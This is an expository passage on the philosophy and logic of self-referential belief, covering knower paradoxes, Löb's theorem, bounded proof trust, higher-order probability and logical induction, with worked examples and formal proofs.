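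The self-assessment is still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 with a negative self-assessment are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 with a positive one. If the agent loses 0.2 points for each conclusion it checks before reporting, it is worth checking the first group but not the second. Agolli therefore thinks that a negative self-assessment should prompt further scrutiny, but should force the agent to give up a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves its results.

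Rewarding the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not reliably improve it either. In another of his examples, an auditing agent sees that two entries share an identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, though identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion. Training for agreement might teach the agent to give up such conclusions or to approve them in its self-assessments.

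Agolli chose the numbers to show that such a case is possible, and acknowledges that no study has found an AI system with the required combination of signal and self-assessment. The closest evidence concerns whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. He cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier reading a language model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating correct from incorrect answers, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgement and 0.5 for chance.

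The example also does not settle whether akrasia can be rational. A defender of the defeat view could say that the signal is part of the agent's evidence, so the self-assessment wrongly classifies the 101 conclusions as unjustified. If the self-assessment could use the signal, or information on how often the conclusions the agent keeps turn out to be sound, it would classify all 101 as justified and the conflict would disappear. Longer reasoning from the information it already has would not remove the conflict.

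## When beliefs about one's own beliefs lead to contradiction

An agent that believes p but judges that belief unjustified may be irrational, but its beliefs can all be true. Other beliefs about one's own beliefs lead to contradictions, even for an agent with unlimited time. These contradictions arise when an agent can think about its beliefs in general.

### Operator or predicate

Most of the logics described so far treat B as an operator, a symbol that turns a sentence p into a longer sentence, Bp. But "some of my beliefs are false" means that there is some x such that I believe x and x is not true. Here x is a variable standing where a name could stand, not a sentence, so an operator cannot attach to it.

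A predicate can, because predicates such as "is long" apply to names. Bolander therefore treats belief as a predicate of sentences and writes the troublesome belief as

∃x (Bx ∧ ¬True(x)),

where ∃x means "there is an x such that". He gives every sentence a code number, which serves as its name. An agent that knows some basic arithmetic can then refer to any sentence in its language, including sentences about its own beliefs. Bφ becomes short for "B applies to the sentence named φ".

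Bolander uses an example with three programs to show the advantage of representing knowledge with a predicate instead of an operator. Two of the programs, Bill and Sue, search the internet for information about cool jazz and report to the third, Ole. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue has, and infers that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz, so Ole needs to question only Bill. With a predicate for knowledge, Ole can express this as "for every x about cool jazz, if Sue knows x, Bill knows x". With operators, a designer would have to foresee the need for such comparisons and add a "knows more than" operator with its own axioms.

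The predicate also doesn't require the agent to be logically omniscient, since a modeller can let B apply to any set of sentences. One advantage of operators is that a program can always determine whether a formula of propositional modal logic is valid, which is impossible for predicate logic. Another is that they fit the view, held by some philosophers, that people believe propositions and not sentences. But the most important objection to the predicate is that it easily produces contradictions.

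### The robot and the striped block

Bolander's robot had to record that it knew nothing about the striped block. With a predicate K for knowledge, it can do this in one sentence, φ: "for every x, if x is about the striped block, I do not know x". Suppose a sentence is about a block if it contains the block's name.

1. The robot knows φ.
2. Whatever the robot knows is true, so it knows no sentence about the striped block.
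3. φ contains the striped block's name, so φ is about the striped block.
4. The robot therefore does not know φ, which contradicts step 1.

Replacing knowledge with belief does not do much to avoid the contradiction. A robot that believes φ can infer that it does not believe φ, but by positive introspection it can also infer that it does. Bolander compares this to someone who claims to know only two things about Malaysia, when knowing that would itself be a third.

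The robot presumably meant that it had no information about the block itself. Bolander first limits φ to objective sentences, which excludes the robot's own claim about what it knows. But the robot knows every truth of logic, including the objective sentence "the striped block is on the floor or it is not". He therefore limits φ further, to atomic sentences and their negations, such as "the striped block is on the floor". This is still too broad, because his language contains the identity sign. That makes "the striped block is the striped block" an atomic sentence, and the robot knows it. The robot would do better to claim only that it doesn't know which other block, if any, the striped block is on or under.

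### The knower sentence

Rewording φ avoids one contradiction, but an agent with arithmetic can construct others. The construction takes a formula with a gap in it and fills the gap with the formula's own name. Filling "__ is short" in this way gives "'__ is short' is short". Now let α be the formula

"the agent does not believe the result of filling __ with its own name".

Let α be the phrase "the agent does not believe the result of filling ___ with its own name". Filling the blank in α with α's name gives a sentence β, "the agent does not believe the result of filling α with its own name". That result is β itself, so β is true exactly when the agent does not believe β, even though β contains no phrase like "this sentence".

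Because sentences have code numbers, filling a gap is a calculation with numbers, and arithmetic can describe it. The diagonalisation lemma states that the method works for any property the language can express. In this case, basic arithmetic proves

β ↔ ¬Bβ.

One half of this equivalence, ¬Bβ → β, has the same form as the patient's premise, "if I do not believe the treatment will help, it will". An ideal agent whose only premise was the patient's could not settle on any set of beliefs. A designer can simply leave the patient's premise out of a knowledge base, but excluding ¬Bβ → β would also require removing some arithmetic.

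In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox about the version of β that says the agent does not know β. Suppose the agent knows β. Then β is true, so the agent does not know β, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore does not know β, and so β is true. But the agent can follow this argument too, and it would then know β, which the argument has shown to be impossible. Somebody else could know β without contradiction, since β is only about what this agent knows.

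Self-referential sentences can also be used to construct justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. Halbach and Horsten (2021) do this in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, where they defend treating knowledge as a predicate.

### Three inconsistent sets of principles

Three theorems based on the paradox place exact limits on the belief principles that an agent's theory can contain. Montague published the first in 1963, Richmond Thomason the second in 1980, and Bolander the third. The principles in each of the last three columns cannot all hold for every sentence φ and ψ.

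| Principle | Formula | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs are true | Bφ → φ | Yes | | |
| The agent believes that they are true | B(Bφ → φ) | Yes | Yes | |
| The agent believes basic arithmetic | Bφ, if arithmetic proves φ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closure under modus ponens | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | | Yes | Yes |
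| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | | Yes | Yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | | | Yes |

The proofs of Montague's and Thomason's theorems start the same way. The agent believes Bβ → β, because it trusts its beliefs, and β → ¬Bβ, because arithmetic proves it. Together these imply ¬Bβ, so the agent believes ¬Bβ. It also believes ¬Bβ → β, so it believes β. By Montague's first principle, the belief ¬Bβ is true, which contradicts the fact that the agent believes β. Thomason does not assume that beliefs are true, but by positive introspection the agent believes Bβ as well as ¬Bβ, which violates consistency. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) describes these as results about idealised knowledge and idealised belief.

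Bolander's theorem assumes neither that the agent's beliefs are true nor that the agent thinks so. The proof takes fifteen lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(β → ¬Bβ) | Arithmetic proves β → ¬Bβ, and the agent believes arithmetic |
| 2 | B(β → ¬Bβ) → (Bβ → B¬Bβ) | Closure |
| 3 | Bβ → B¬Bβ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Bβ → BBβ | Positive introspection |
| 5 | Bβ → (BBβ ∧ B¬Bβ) | Lines 3 and 4 |
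| 6 | ¬(BBβ ∧ B¬Bβ) → ¬Bβ | Line 5, reversed |
| 7 | ¬(BBβ ∧ B¬Bβ) | Consistency, applied to Bβ |
| 8 | ¬Bβ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬Bβ → B¬Bβ | Negative introspection |
| 10 | B¬Bβ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | B(¬Bβ → β) | Arithmetic proves ¬Bβ → β, and the agent believes arithmetic |
| 12 | B(¬Bβ → β) → (B¬Bβ → Bβ) | Closure |
| 13 | B¬Bβ → Bβ | Lines 11 and 12 |
| 14 | Bβ | Lines 10 and 13 |
| 15 | Bβ ∧ ¬Bβ | Lines 8 and 14 |

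Lines 1 to 8 show that the agent does not believe β, because believing it would give the agent contradictory beliefs about itself. In lines 9 to 14, the agent notices that it does not believe β, recognises that this makes β true, and so believes it.

Closure, consistency and the two introspection principles are the axioms of KD45, the usual logic of ideal belief. Zoe's model satisfied all four because its language could not express β. When belief is a predicate and the agent knows some arithmetic, the same axioms lead to a contradiction.

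The proof first uses negative introspection in line 9. Without it, the proof shows only that β is true and the agent does not believe it, which is not a contradiction. The other four principles are consistent, since they hold if the agent believes exactly what standard arithmetic can prove. In that case, β is the sentence Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. A real program could not achieve full negative introspection anyway, so giving it up may not be much of a loss.

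In *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, Perlis (1986) says that Montague's result turned researchers away from predicates and towards operators. He argues that operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference, and *Languages with Self Reference II* makes the same point. Bolander's proof supports this, because it relies on B being a predicate only to obtain β. Operators are safe because they limit what the language can express, and an operator language with some other way of forming β would be inconsistent too.

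### How far can an agent trust its own reasoning?

Thomason's agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" for every φ. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows how dangerous this trust is by itself. Löb's theorem is about what formal systems can prove, but the logician Raymond Smullyan restated it in the 1980s as a result about people who reason about themselves. His main types of reasoner build on one another:

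| Type | What the reasoner is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sooner or later believes every truth of propositional logic, and believes q whenever they believe p and p → q |
| 2 | Also believes, for every p and q, "if I believe p and p → q, I will believe q" |
| 3 | Also has positive introspection |
| 4 | Also believes that they have positive introspection |

Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if, for every p, there is a sentence λ such that the reasoner believes λ ↔ (Bλ → p). The diagonalisation lemma gives such a λ for any reasoner who knows basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem implies that a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who believes Bp → p also believes p.

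Suppose the patient who thinks "if I believe the treatment will help, it will" is a reasoner of this kind. Let p be "the treatment will help", and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "if I believe λ, then p".

1. She reasons that if she believes λ, she will also believe Bλ → p, because the two are equivalent. By positive introspection she will believe Bλ, so she will believe p. She therefore believes Bλ → Bp.
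2. Her premise is Bp → p, so she believes Bλ → p.
3. This is equivalent to λ, so she believes λ.
4. By positive introspection, she believes Bλ.
5. From steps 2 and 4, she believes p.

Here the patient has to believe that the treatment will help, although she has no medical evidence. In Moore's autoepistemic logic, she could reasonably have no opinion about it. Smullyan calls reasoners modest if they believe "if I believe p, then p" only when they believe p. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest.

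If such a reasoner trusts all their beliefs, they will therefore believe everything, including that 0 = 1. Trusting only their own consistency has the same result. A reasoner who believes they will never believe 0 = 1 also believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem they then believe that 0 = 1. This is a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Stable sets, by contrast, contain "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ and can still be consistent, because no λ exists in Moore's language.

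### Agents with limited time or proof length

Smullyan's reasoners have unlimited time to draw conclusions. A limited agent can attach a time to its beliefs, which prevents the knower sentence from leading to a contradiction. Let β₅ be equivalent to "I do not believe β₅ at step 5", and suppose that an agent in step-logic starts with this equivalence but not with β₅. At step 6 it notes that it did not believe β₅ at step 5, and at step 7 it infers β₅. This belief is true, and holding it at step 7 causes no contradiction because β₅ is only about step 5.

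An agent can also have some trust in its own proofs if their length is limited. For any particular sentence p and number k, a formal system can prove "if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p" by checking every text up to that length. The system either finds a proof of p, which proves p, or establishes that no such proof exists, and the conditional follows in both cases. But the number of texts grows exponentially with k, so this soon becomes impractical. An agent would want one general argument that its short proofs are reliable.

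Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that such an argument runs into Löb's theorem again. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let □ₙp(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most n characters. If a system proves

for every k, □f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k. The function f sets the length of the proofs that the system trusts, and it has to grow fast enough. A proof about a particular k must at least write k down, which takes a number of digits proportional to its logarithm (about 330 binary digits if k is 10¹⁰⁰). The system must also be able to prove that its proofs exist, which takes further characters. In a well-designed system, Critch expects it to be enough that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k. Trusting proofs of up to k characters easily meets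 this condition.

A limited agent can therefore justify trusting its short proofs case by case, but justifying that trust in general would commit it to the conclusions themselves. The theorem applies only when k is above some threshold, which it doesn't give.

Critch applies the bounded theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. His program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large enough, even though each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, which would lead one to expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none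 of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. To prove the result, let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". By the program's design, a proof of p(k) within the limit makes p(k) true, so the theorem implies p(k) for every large enough k.

The sentence p(k) is about what the program will do, so FairBot's conclusion is a prediction about its own behaviour. The theorem applies because this behaviour depends on what the program can prove about it.

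### Restricting the principles to safe sentences

One can restore consistency by dropping a belief principle, changing the underlying logic or replacing outright belief with probabilities. Three other proposals keep the predicate and all the principles, but apply the principles only to certain sentences. The agent can still write down the knower sentence, but cannot use the principles to reason about it.

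Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's sets of principles are consistent if one applies them only to regular sentences. In a regular sentence, the belief predicate applies only to the names of particular regular sentences, never to a variable. This blocks the proofs because β applies the predicate to a variable, so the agent need not believe that β → ¬Bβ. But regular sentences can express only what an operator could. They cannot express "Some of my beliefs are false", so the agent loses the main advantage of the predicate.

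In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus allowed some generalisations about belief. They added special variables for sentences and a truth predicate, so that the agent can express "for every sentence X, if the system utters X, it believes that X is true". The belief predicate still never applies directly to a variable, which makes simple claims cumbersome to write. Bolander also objects that their axioms do not ensure that the new variables range over any sentences. If the variables range over none, every generalisation about all sentences is trivially true, and the consistency result follows almost immediately from the earlier one.

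Bolander's method uses a dependency graph, a diagram with a link from each sentence to the sentences its truth depends on. "φ and ψ" links to φ and to ψ, a generalisation links to all its instances, and Bφ links to φ. A sentence is self-referential if following the links leads back to it. For the knower sentence, the path runs from β to an instance that contains Bβ, then back to β. If every path ends, one can work backwards from the ends and give every sentence a truth value without contradiction.

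To make the paths end, Bolander removes the link from Bφ to φ wherever the principles do not apply to φ. He proves that every endless path repeatedly uses links from Bφ to φ to reach ungrounded sentences, which are those that apply the predicate directly to a variable. The principles are therefore consistent when applied only to grounded sentences. These include "I know that Bill knows something I do not", because the generalisation appears in it only by name. But "Bill knows something I do not" is ungrounded, so the agent cannot use the principles to infer it from the first sentence.

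His second result extends the principles to protected sentences, in which any generalisation about beliefs is restricted to regular ones. An agent can then reason about the sentence "none of my regular beliefs contradict each other", but not about "none of my beliefs contradict each other".

| Sentence | Regular | Grounded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
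| I know that Bill knows something I do not | No | Yes | Yes |
| None of my regular beliefs contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
| None of my beliefs contradict each other | No | No | No |
| The knower sentence β | No | No | No |

The second result shows only that the principles are consistent with one another. Bolander proves it with a model in which the agent believes a protected sentence exactly when it is true, so this agent knows every truth that a protected sentence can express. A premise about the agent's ignorance may still contradict the principles. For example, "I know no atomic sentence about the striped block" is protected, but it contradicts the principle that the agent knows elementary logic, because such an agent knows the atomic sentence saying that the block is identical to itself.

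Extending the principles so that protected sentences could generalise about all grounded beliefs, not just regular ones, would bring the contradictions back. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that some consistent sets of instances of the principles cannot be enlarged without contradiction, but that no program could list the members of any such set. A designer therefore has to choose a smaller set that is large enough for the agent's task.

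With Bolander's restriction, an agent can reason about the sentence "some of my regular beliefs are false". This is enough for a robot that suspects it has misjudged where a block is, but not for one that suspects that one of its general beliefs about its own beliefs is mistaken.

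## Degrees of belief about one's own degrees of belief

The knower sentence leads to a contradiction for an agent that must either believe a sentence or not believe it. An agent with credences has options in between, such as a credence of one half. But credences also bring a new kind of uncertainty. Zoe might think there is probably a hen in the yard but be unsure how confident she is. A credence about one's own credences is called a higher-order probability.

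### A credence function at each world

*On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* (Samet 1997) models this by replacing the arrows between worlds with numbers. Each world has a probability distribution over all the worlds, which gives the agent's credences there. "Zoe's credence in p is r" is true at a world if the distribution there assigns total probability r to the worlds where p is true. Since this sentence can be true at some worlds and false at others, Zoe can have a credence in it too.

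Suppose there are only two worlds, w1 with a hen and w2 without one. The clucking is a little clearer at w1, so Zoe's credence that there is a hen is 0.8 at w1 and 0.3 at w2. At w1, she therefore has credence 0.8 that her credence in there being a hen is 0.8, and credence 0.2 that it is 0.3.

If Zoe thinks that her credence might be 0.3, what makes 0.8 her real credence? One answer is that her real credence is the average of those she thinks she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Samet calls this requirement averaging. A related requirement is the reflection principle in its present-time form, also known as Miller's principle:

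P(A | my credence in A is r) = r,

where the vertical bar means "given that". Haim Gaifman studied conditions of this kind in a 1988 paper on higher-order probabilities. Zoe's credences violate both requirements:

| | At w1 | At w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a hen | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average of the credences she thinks she might have | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 |
| Credence in a hen, given that her credence is 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
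| Credence in a hen, given that her credence is 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows contain only 1 and 0 because her credence is different at each world. If she learned that it was 0.8, she would know that she was at w1 and that there was a hen.

### Averaging leaves little room for uncertainty

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey rejected the requirement that people be certain of their own credences, but regarded averaging as essential. Samet proved that, in his models, averaging and present-time reflection are equivalent, and an agent that satisfies them is certain that it is certain of its own credences. Skyrms and Jeffrey's position therefore departs less from that requirement than it seems to. The proof treats credences as the probabilities of moving between worlds.

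1. Imagine a token that moves from world to world. At each move, its chance of going to a given world is the credence that Zoe has in that world where the token now stands.
2. If the token starts at w1, its chance of being at w1 is 0.8 after one move, 0.70 after two and 0.65 after three, and the figure approaches 0.6. The chance after two moves is the average from the table.
3. Averaging requires the chances after two moves to be the same as after one, so the chances must already have settled after the first move.
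4. Take a group of worlds that the token never leaves and in which it can get from any world to any other. Only one set of settled chances is possible there, so Zoe has the same credences throughout the group. She gives no credence to worlds outside it, so she is certain what her credences are.
5. From any remaining world, the token eventually leaves for good. Settled chances give such worlds a probability of 0, so Zoe never gives them any credence.

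In the two-world case, Zoe can satisfy averaging in only two ways. Either her credence that there is a hen is the same at both worlds, whatever its value, or she is certain at w1 that there is a hen and certain at w2 that there isn't. In both cases she is certain what her credence is.

Step 5 leaves one exception. Suppose Zoe is certain at world a that there is a hen, and certain at world b that there is none. At world c, she gives a credence of one half to each of a and b, and none to c itself. At c, her credence that there is a hen is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, so she satisfies averaging. Yet she is sure that her credence is either 1 or 0. She is therefore unsure what her credence is, but wrongly certain that she is sure of it.

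*Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities* (Samet 2000) extends the result to infinitely many worlds and to estimates of quantities. If John estimates that his neighbour is 75 years old, one would expect him to estimate his own estimate at 75 too. This requirement is equivalent to averaging. Being certain that one is certain of one's credences is a weaker condition, as Samet's counterexample shows. In one world, the agent is certain that it is in a second world, but in the second world its credence in being there is only one half. If only the second world has a hen, then in the first world the agent is certain that there is a hen and also certain that its credence in a hen is one half.

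### Must an uncertain agent be irrational?

An agent with inexact access to its credences will normally violate averaging. The two-world case suggests that this is a flaw in the requirement rather than in the agent. Learning that her credence is 0.8 would give Zoe new evidence about the hen, so it would be odd for her to ignore it and stay at 0.8.

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, discusses the same problem for people who are unsure which credences their evidence supports. He argues that the standard reflection principles are too strong, because they rule out any interesting uncertainty of this kind. Adam Elga had proposed in 2013 that one should defer to the credences that the right credence function would have if it learned that it was the right one. At w1 that learning would take Zoe from 0.8 to 1, so she satisfies Elga's principle, but Dorst considers it too weak. A later version of Dorst's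 *Evidence* proposes a principle called Trust. Its simplest form replaces an exact figure with a threshold:

P(A | the right credence in A is at least t) ≥ t.

Zoe also satisfies this principle if we read "the right credence" as "my credence". Given that her credence in a hen is at least 0.8, her credence in one is 1. Given that it is at least 0.3, which she already knows, it stays at 0.8 or 0.3. She would violate the principle if her credence were 0.3 when there was a hen and 0.8 when there wasn't, because if she learned that she was confident of a hen, she could then conclude that there was none. The threshold form seems better suited to limited agents, since it allows them to be unsure of their credences as long as those credences tend to be higher when the claim is true.

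### Credences about future credences

When Bas van Fraassen named the reflection principle in 1984, he was concerned with future credences:

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r.

This version doesn't force Zoe to be certain of anything, because the two credence functions are different. Suppose she expects to hear clear clucking tomorrow with probability 0.6 and faint clucking with probability 0.4. Clear clucking would raise her credence in a hen to 0.8, and faint clucking would lower it to 0.3. She satisfies reflection if her credences today, conditional on each sound, are also 0.8 and 0.3. Her credence in a hen today is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and she can still be unsure whether it will be 0.8 or 0.3 tomorrow.

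Samet notes that his result about averaging does not carry over to this case. Suppose Zoe's credence in a hen is 0.6 today and, as in the two-world case, will be 0.8 tomorrow if there is a hen and 0.3 if there is not. The average is 0.6, as it should be, but given that tomorrow's credence is 0.8, today's credence in a hen is 1, not 0.8. Samet (1999), *Bayesianism without learning*, uses the stronger condition to define a Bayesian agent as one whose earlier credences, conditioned on its later ones, agree with the later ones, even if it never becomes certain of any new fact.

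Few philosophers think that rationality always requires deferring to one's future credences. Zoe may be certain today that there is a hen in the yard, but know that in a year she will have forgotten and her credence will be one half. She has no reason to lower her credence now. If she were unsure, she should not become confident that there is a hen because she expects to take a medicine that makes people imagine clucking. Deferring is plausible when she expects to change her credences only by learning more or reasoning better. A limited reasoner therefore has to judge whether its later reasoning will be better than its current reasoning.

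### The liar with probabilities

Even an agent with unlimited time meets a version of the liar paradox if it can refer to its own credences. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in γ is below 0.5". If the agent always knew its exact credences, it could not have any credence in γ:

- If its credence were below 0.5, it would be certain of this, so it would be certain that γ was true and have a credence of 1.
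- If its credence were 0.5 or more, it would be certain of this, so it would be certain that γ was false and have a credence of 0.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that a tiny loss of precision is enough to avoid the contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that announced the result, explains that a language cannot contain a predicate for its own truths but can contain a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. Their reflection principle is

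if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1,

for all fractions a and b. If the agent's credence in a sentence is 0.72, it is certain that the credence lies between 0.71 and 0.73, and also between 0.7199 and 0.7201. But the principle never requires it to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.72.

The agent's credence in γ must then be exactly 0.5, because the principle still rules out any other value. The agent is certain that this credence lies within any given distance of 0.5, however small, but it can give credence 0.5 to the claim that it is below 0.5. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence at once.

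The remaining error is small but has odd effects. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "my credence in G is less than 1". If that credence were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of G. Its credence in G is therefore 1, which makes G false. So the agent is certain that its credence in G is less than 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number fits, so the agent is certain that other numbers exist. Any such agent gives probability 0 to every set of theories that describe only the ordinary numbers.

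Other theories of self-referential probability have different drawbacks. In Campbell-Moore (2015), *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1, and the introspection principles have to use a truth predicate. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) compares probability with theories of truth, which usually avoid the paradox by giving up one of two principles. One of these principles is that whatever is true is so. The matching principle for credences, that whatever a person is certain of is so, already fails because people can be certain of something false, so there is some hope of a consistent theory.

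The 2013 result does not describe a limited reasoner. Its agent gives a credence of 1 to every theorem, and the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them.

### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory requires logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this is a mathematical truth, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of the digit until it has worked it out.

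The reasoner assigns each sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. This price is its credence in the sentence, and it will buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. Each share pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders follow fixed strategies for responding to the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where an outcome is possible if the list has not yet ruled it out.

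The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. This criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, which requires that nobody be able to construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose money. An agent fails the older standard if a bookmaker has proved even one theorem that the agent has not, because the bookmaker can then win money from the agent for certain.

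The inductor learns from patterns it cannot yet prove. If an efficient procedure generates one theorem after another, the inductor's prices for them on the days they appear approach 1, even if the prover takes far longer to reach them. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the theorems at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, came to trust later ones without proof. The logic of belief levels could not represent this kind of evidence.

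### What an inductor believes about its own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so a sentence of arithmetic can describe them. Write Pₙ for the prices on day n, let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, and let a and b be two bounds. (The full theorem lets the bounds change from day to day.) The theorem on introspection says that there are error terms δₙ and εₙ, both shrinking towards 0, such that:

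- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

When a price is clearly inside or clearly outside a range, the inductor becomes nearly certain which is the case. For example, let φₙ be "the nth digit of π is a 7", and suppose that no efficient method predicts these digits. The price of φₙ will approach 0.1, and the price of "my price for φₙ today is between 0.09 and 0.11" will approach 1. If the second price did not approach 1, a trader who could see the price of φₙ would keep buying the sentence about it and collect the payout once the prover had checked the calculation.

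The theorem does not cover prices within δₙ of a bound. A trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change, so it cannot react fully to the difference between a price just below a and one just above it.

This gap is also what saves the inductor from the liar. For each day n, let χₙ be equivalent to "my price for χₙ on day n is below 0.5". The theorem on paradox resistance says that

Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.5 as n grows,

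and the same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the price were noticeably below 0.5 on day after day, every χₙ would be true, and a trader would profit by buying. If it were noticeably above, every χₙ would be false, and a trader would profit by selling. The price therefore settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

On a late enough day, the inductor's beliefs about its own price for χₙ look like this:

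| Sentence about today's price for χₙ | Price of the sentence |
|---|---|
| It is between 0.49 and 0.51 | Close to 1 |
| It is below 0.5 | Close to 0.5 |
| It is below 0.4 | Close to 0 |

The middle row has to match the price of χₙ, since the two sentences are equivalent. Unlike the credence in γ, the inductor's price is an ordinary fraction, so on each day χₙ is either true or false. An observer with enough computing power can later calculate the price exactly and find out which.

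Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of averaging:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)"),

where Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0. Unlike Zoe, who expected 0.70 when her credence was 0.8, the inductor's estimate of its own credence becomes as accurate as one likes. This agrees with Samet's result, since the inductor also comes close to being certain of its credences.

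### Trusting one's future prices

An inductor also expects its price to be the same on average in the future:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)"),

where f(n) is a later day that the inductor can work out easily enough. If it expected a sentence to become more expensive, a trader could buy the sentence now.

A reasoner does not necessarily trust its future beliefs just because its current credence equals its expected future credence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, imagine a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in φ that expects to learn later whether φ is true, and then to assign φ a credence of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected future credence is still 0.5, but it should not rely on its future opinion.

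A better expression of trust has the same threshold form as Dorst's principle:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0". This is false when φ is a liar sentence about the later price, equivalent to "P_later(φ) < p". Given that the later price is above p, φ is false, so its price now should be 0. The theorem on self-trust therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

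E_now[1(φ) × I(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p × E_now[I(P_later(φ) > p)].

Here 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 if the later price is at most p, and rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above p. If I were a yes-or-no test, dividing both sides by the expectation on the right would give the earlier formula. The formula means that the inductor expects φ to be true at least a proportion p of the time when φ's later price is clearly above p. The later price of the liar sentence ends up so close to p that I is almost 0.

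An inductor can therefore trust its future opinions without running into Löb's theorem, which implies that a reasoner that trusts all its own beliefs outright ends up believing everything. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor also becomes nearly certain as n grows that its background theory proves no contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer. But the probability it assigns to the theory being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 0 or 1, because the theory can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency.

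The theorem does not cover forgetting or mind-altering medicine, because the list of proved sentences only grows and P_later stands for the output of a fixed program. A robot that ran this program could predict the program's later prices well and still be wrong about its own later credences, if its memory failed or somebody replaced the program. To predict its own credences this way, it would also need to believe that it would keep running the program correctly.

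### How long does an inductor take?

All these guarantees hold only as n grows without limit. Changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days gives another inductor, so one that was wrong about all its own prices for the first million days could still meet the definition. The theorem on introspection also concerns sequences of sentences, so it doesn't guarantee that the inductor will be right about its own price for a particular sentence on a particular day.

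There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any figure below 1, a day after which the theorem's price would always stay above that figure. To find out whether φ was a theorem, one could search for a proof and at the same time look for a day on which the price of φ was lower than a theorem's price could be by then. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price approaches something less than 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches together would decide, for any sentence, whether it is provable, which no program can do.

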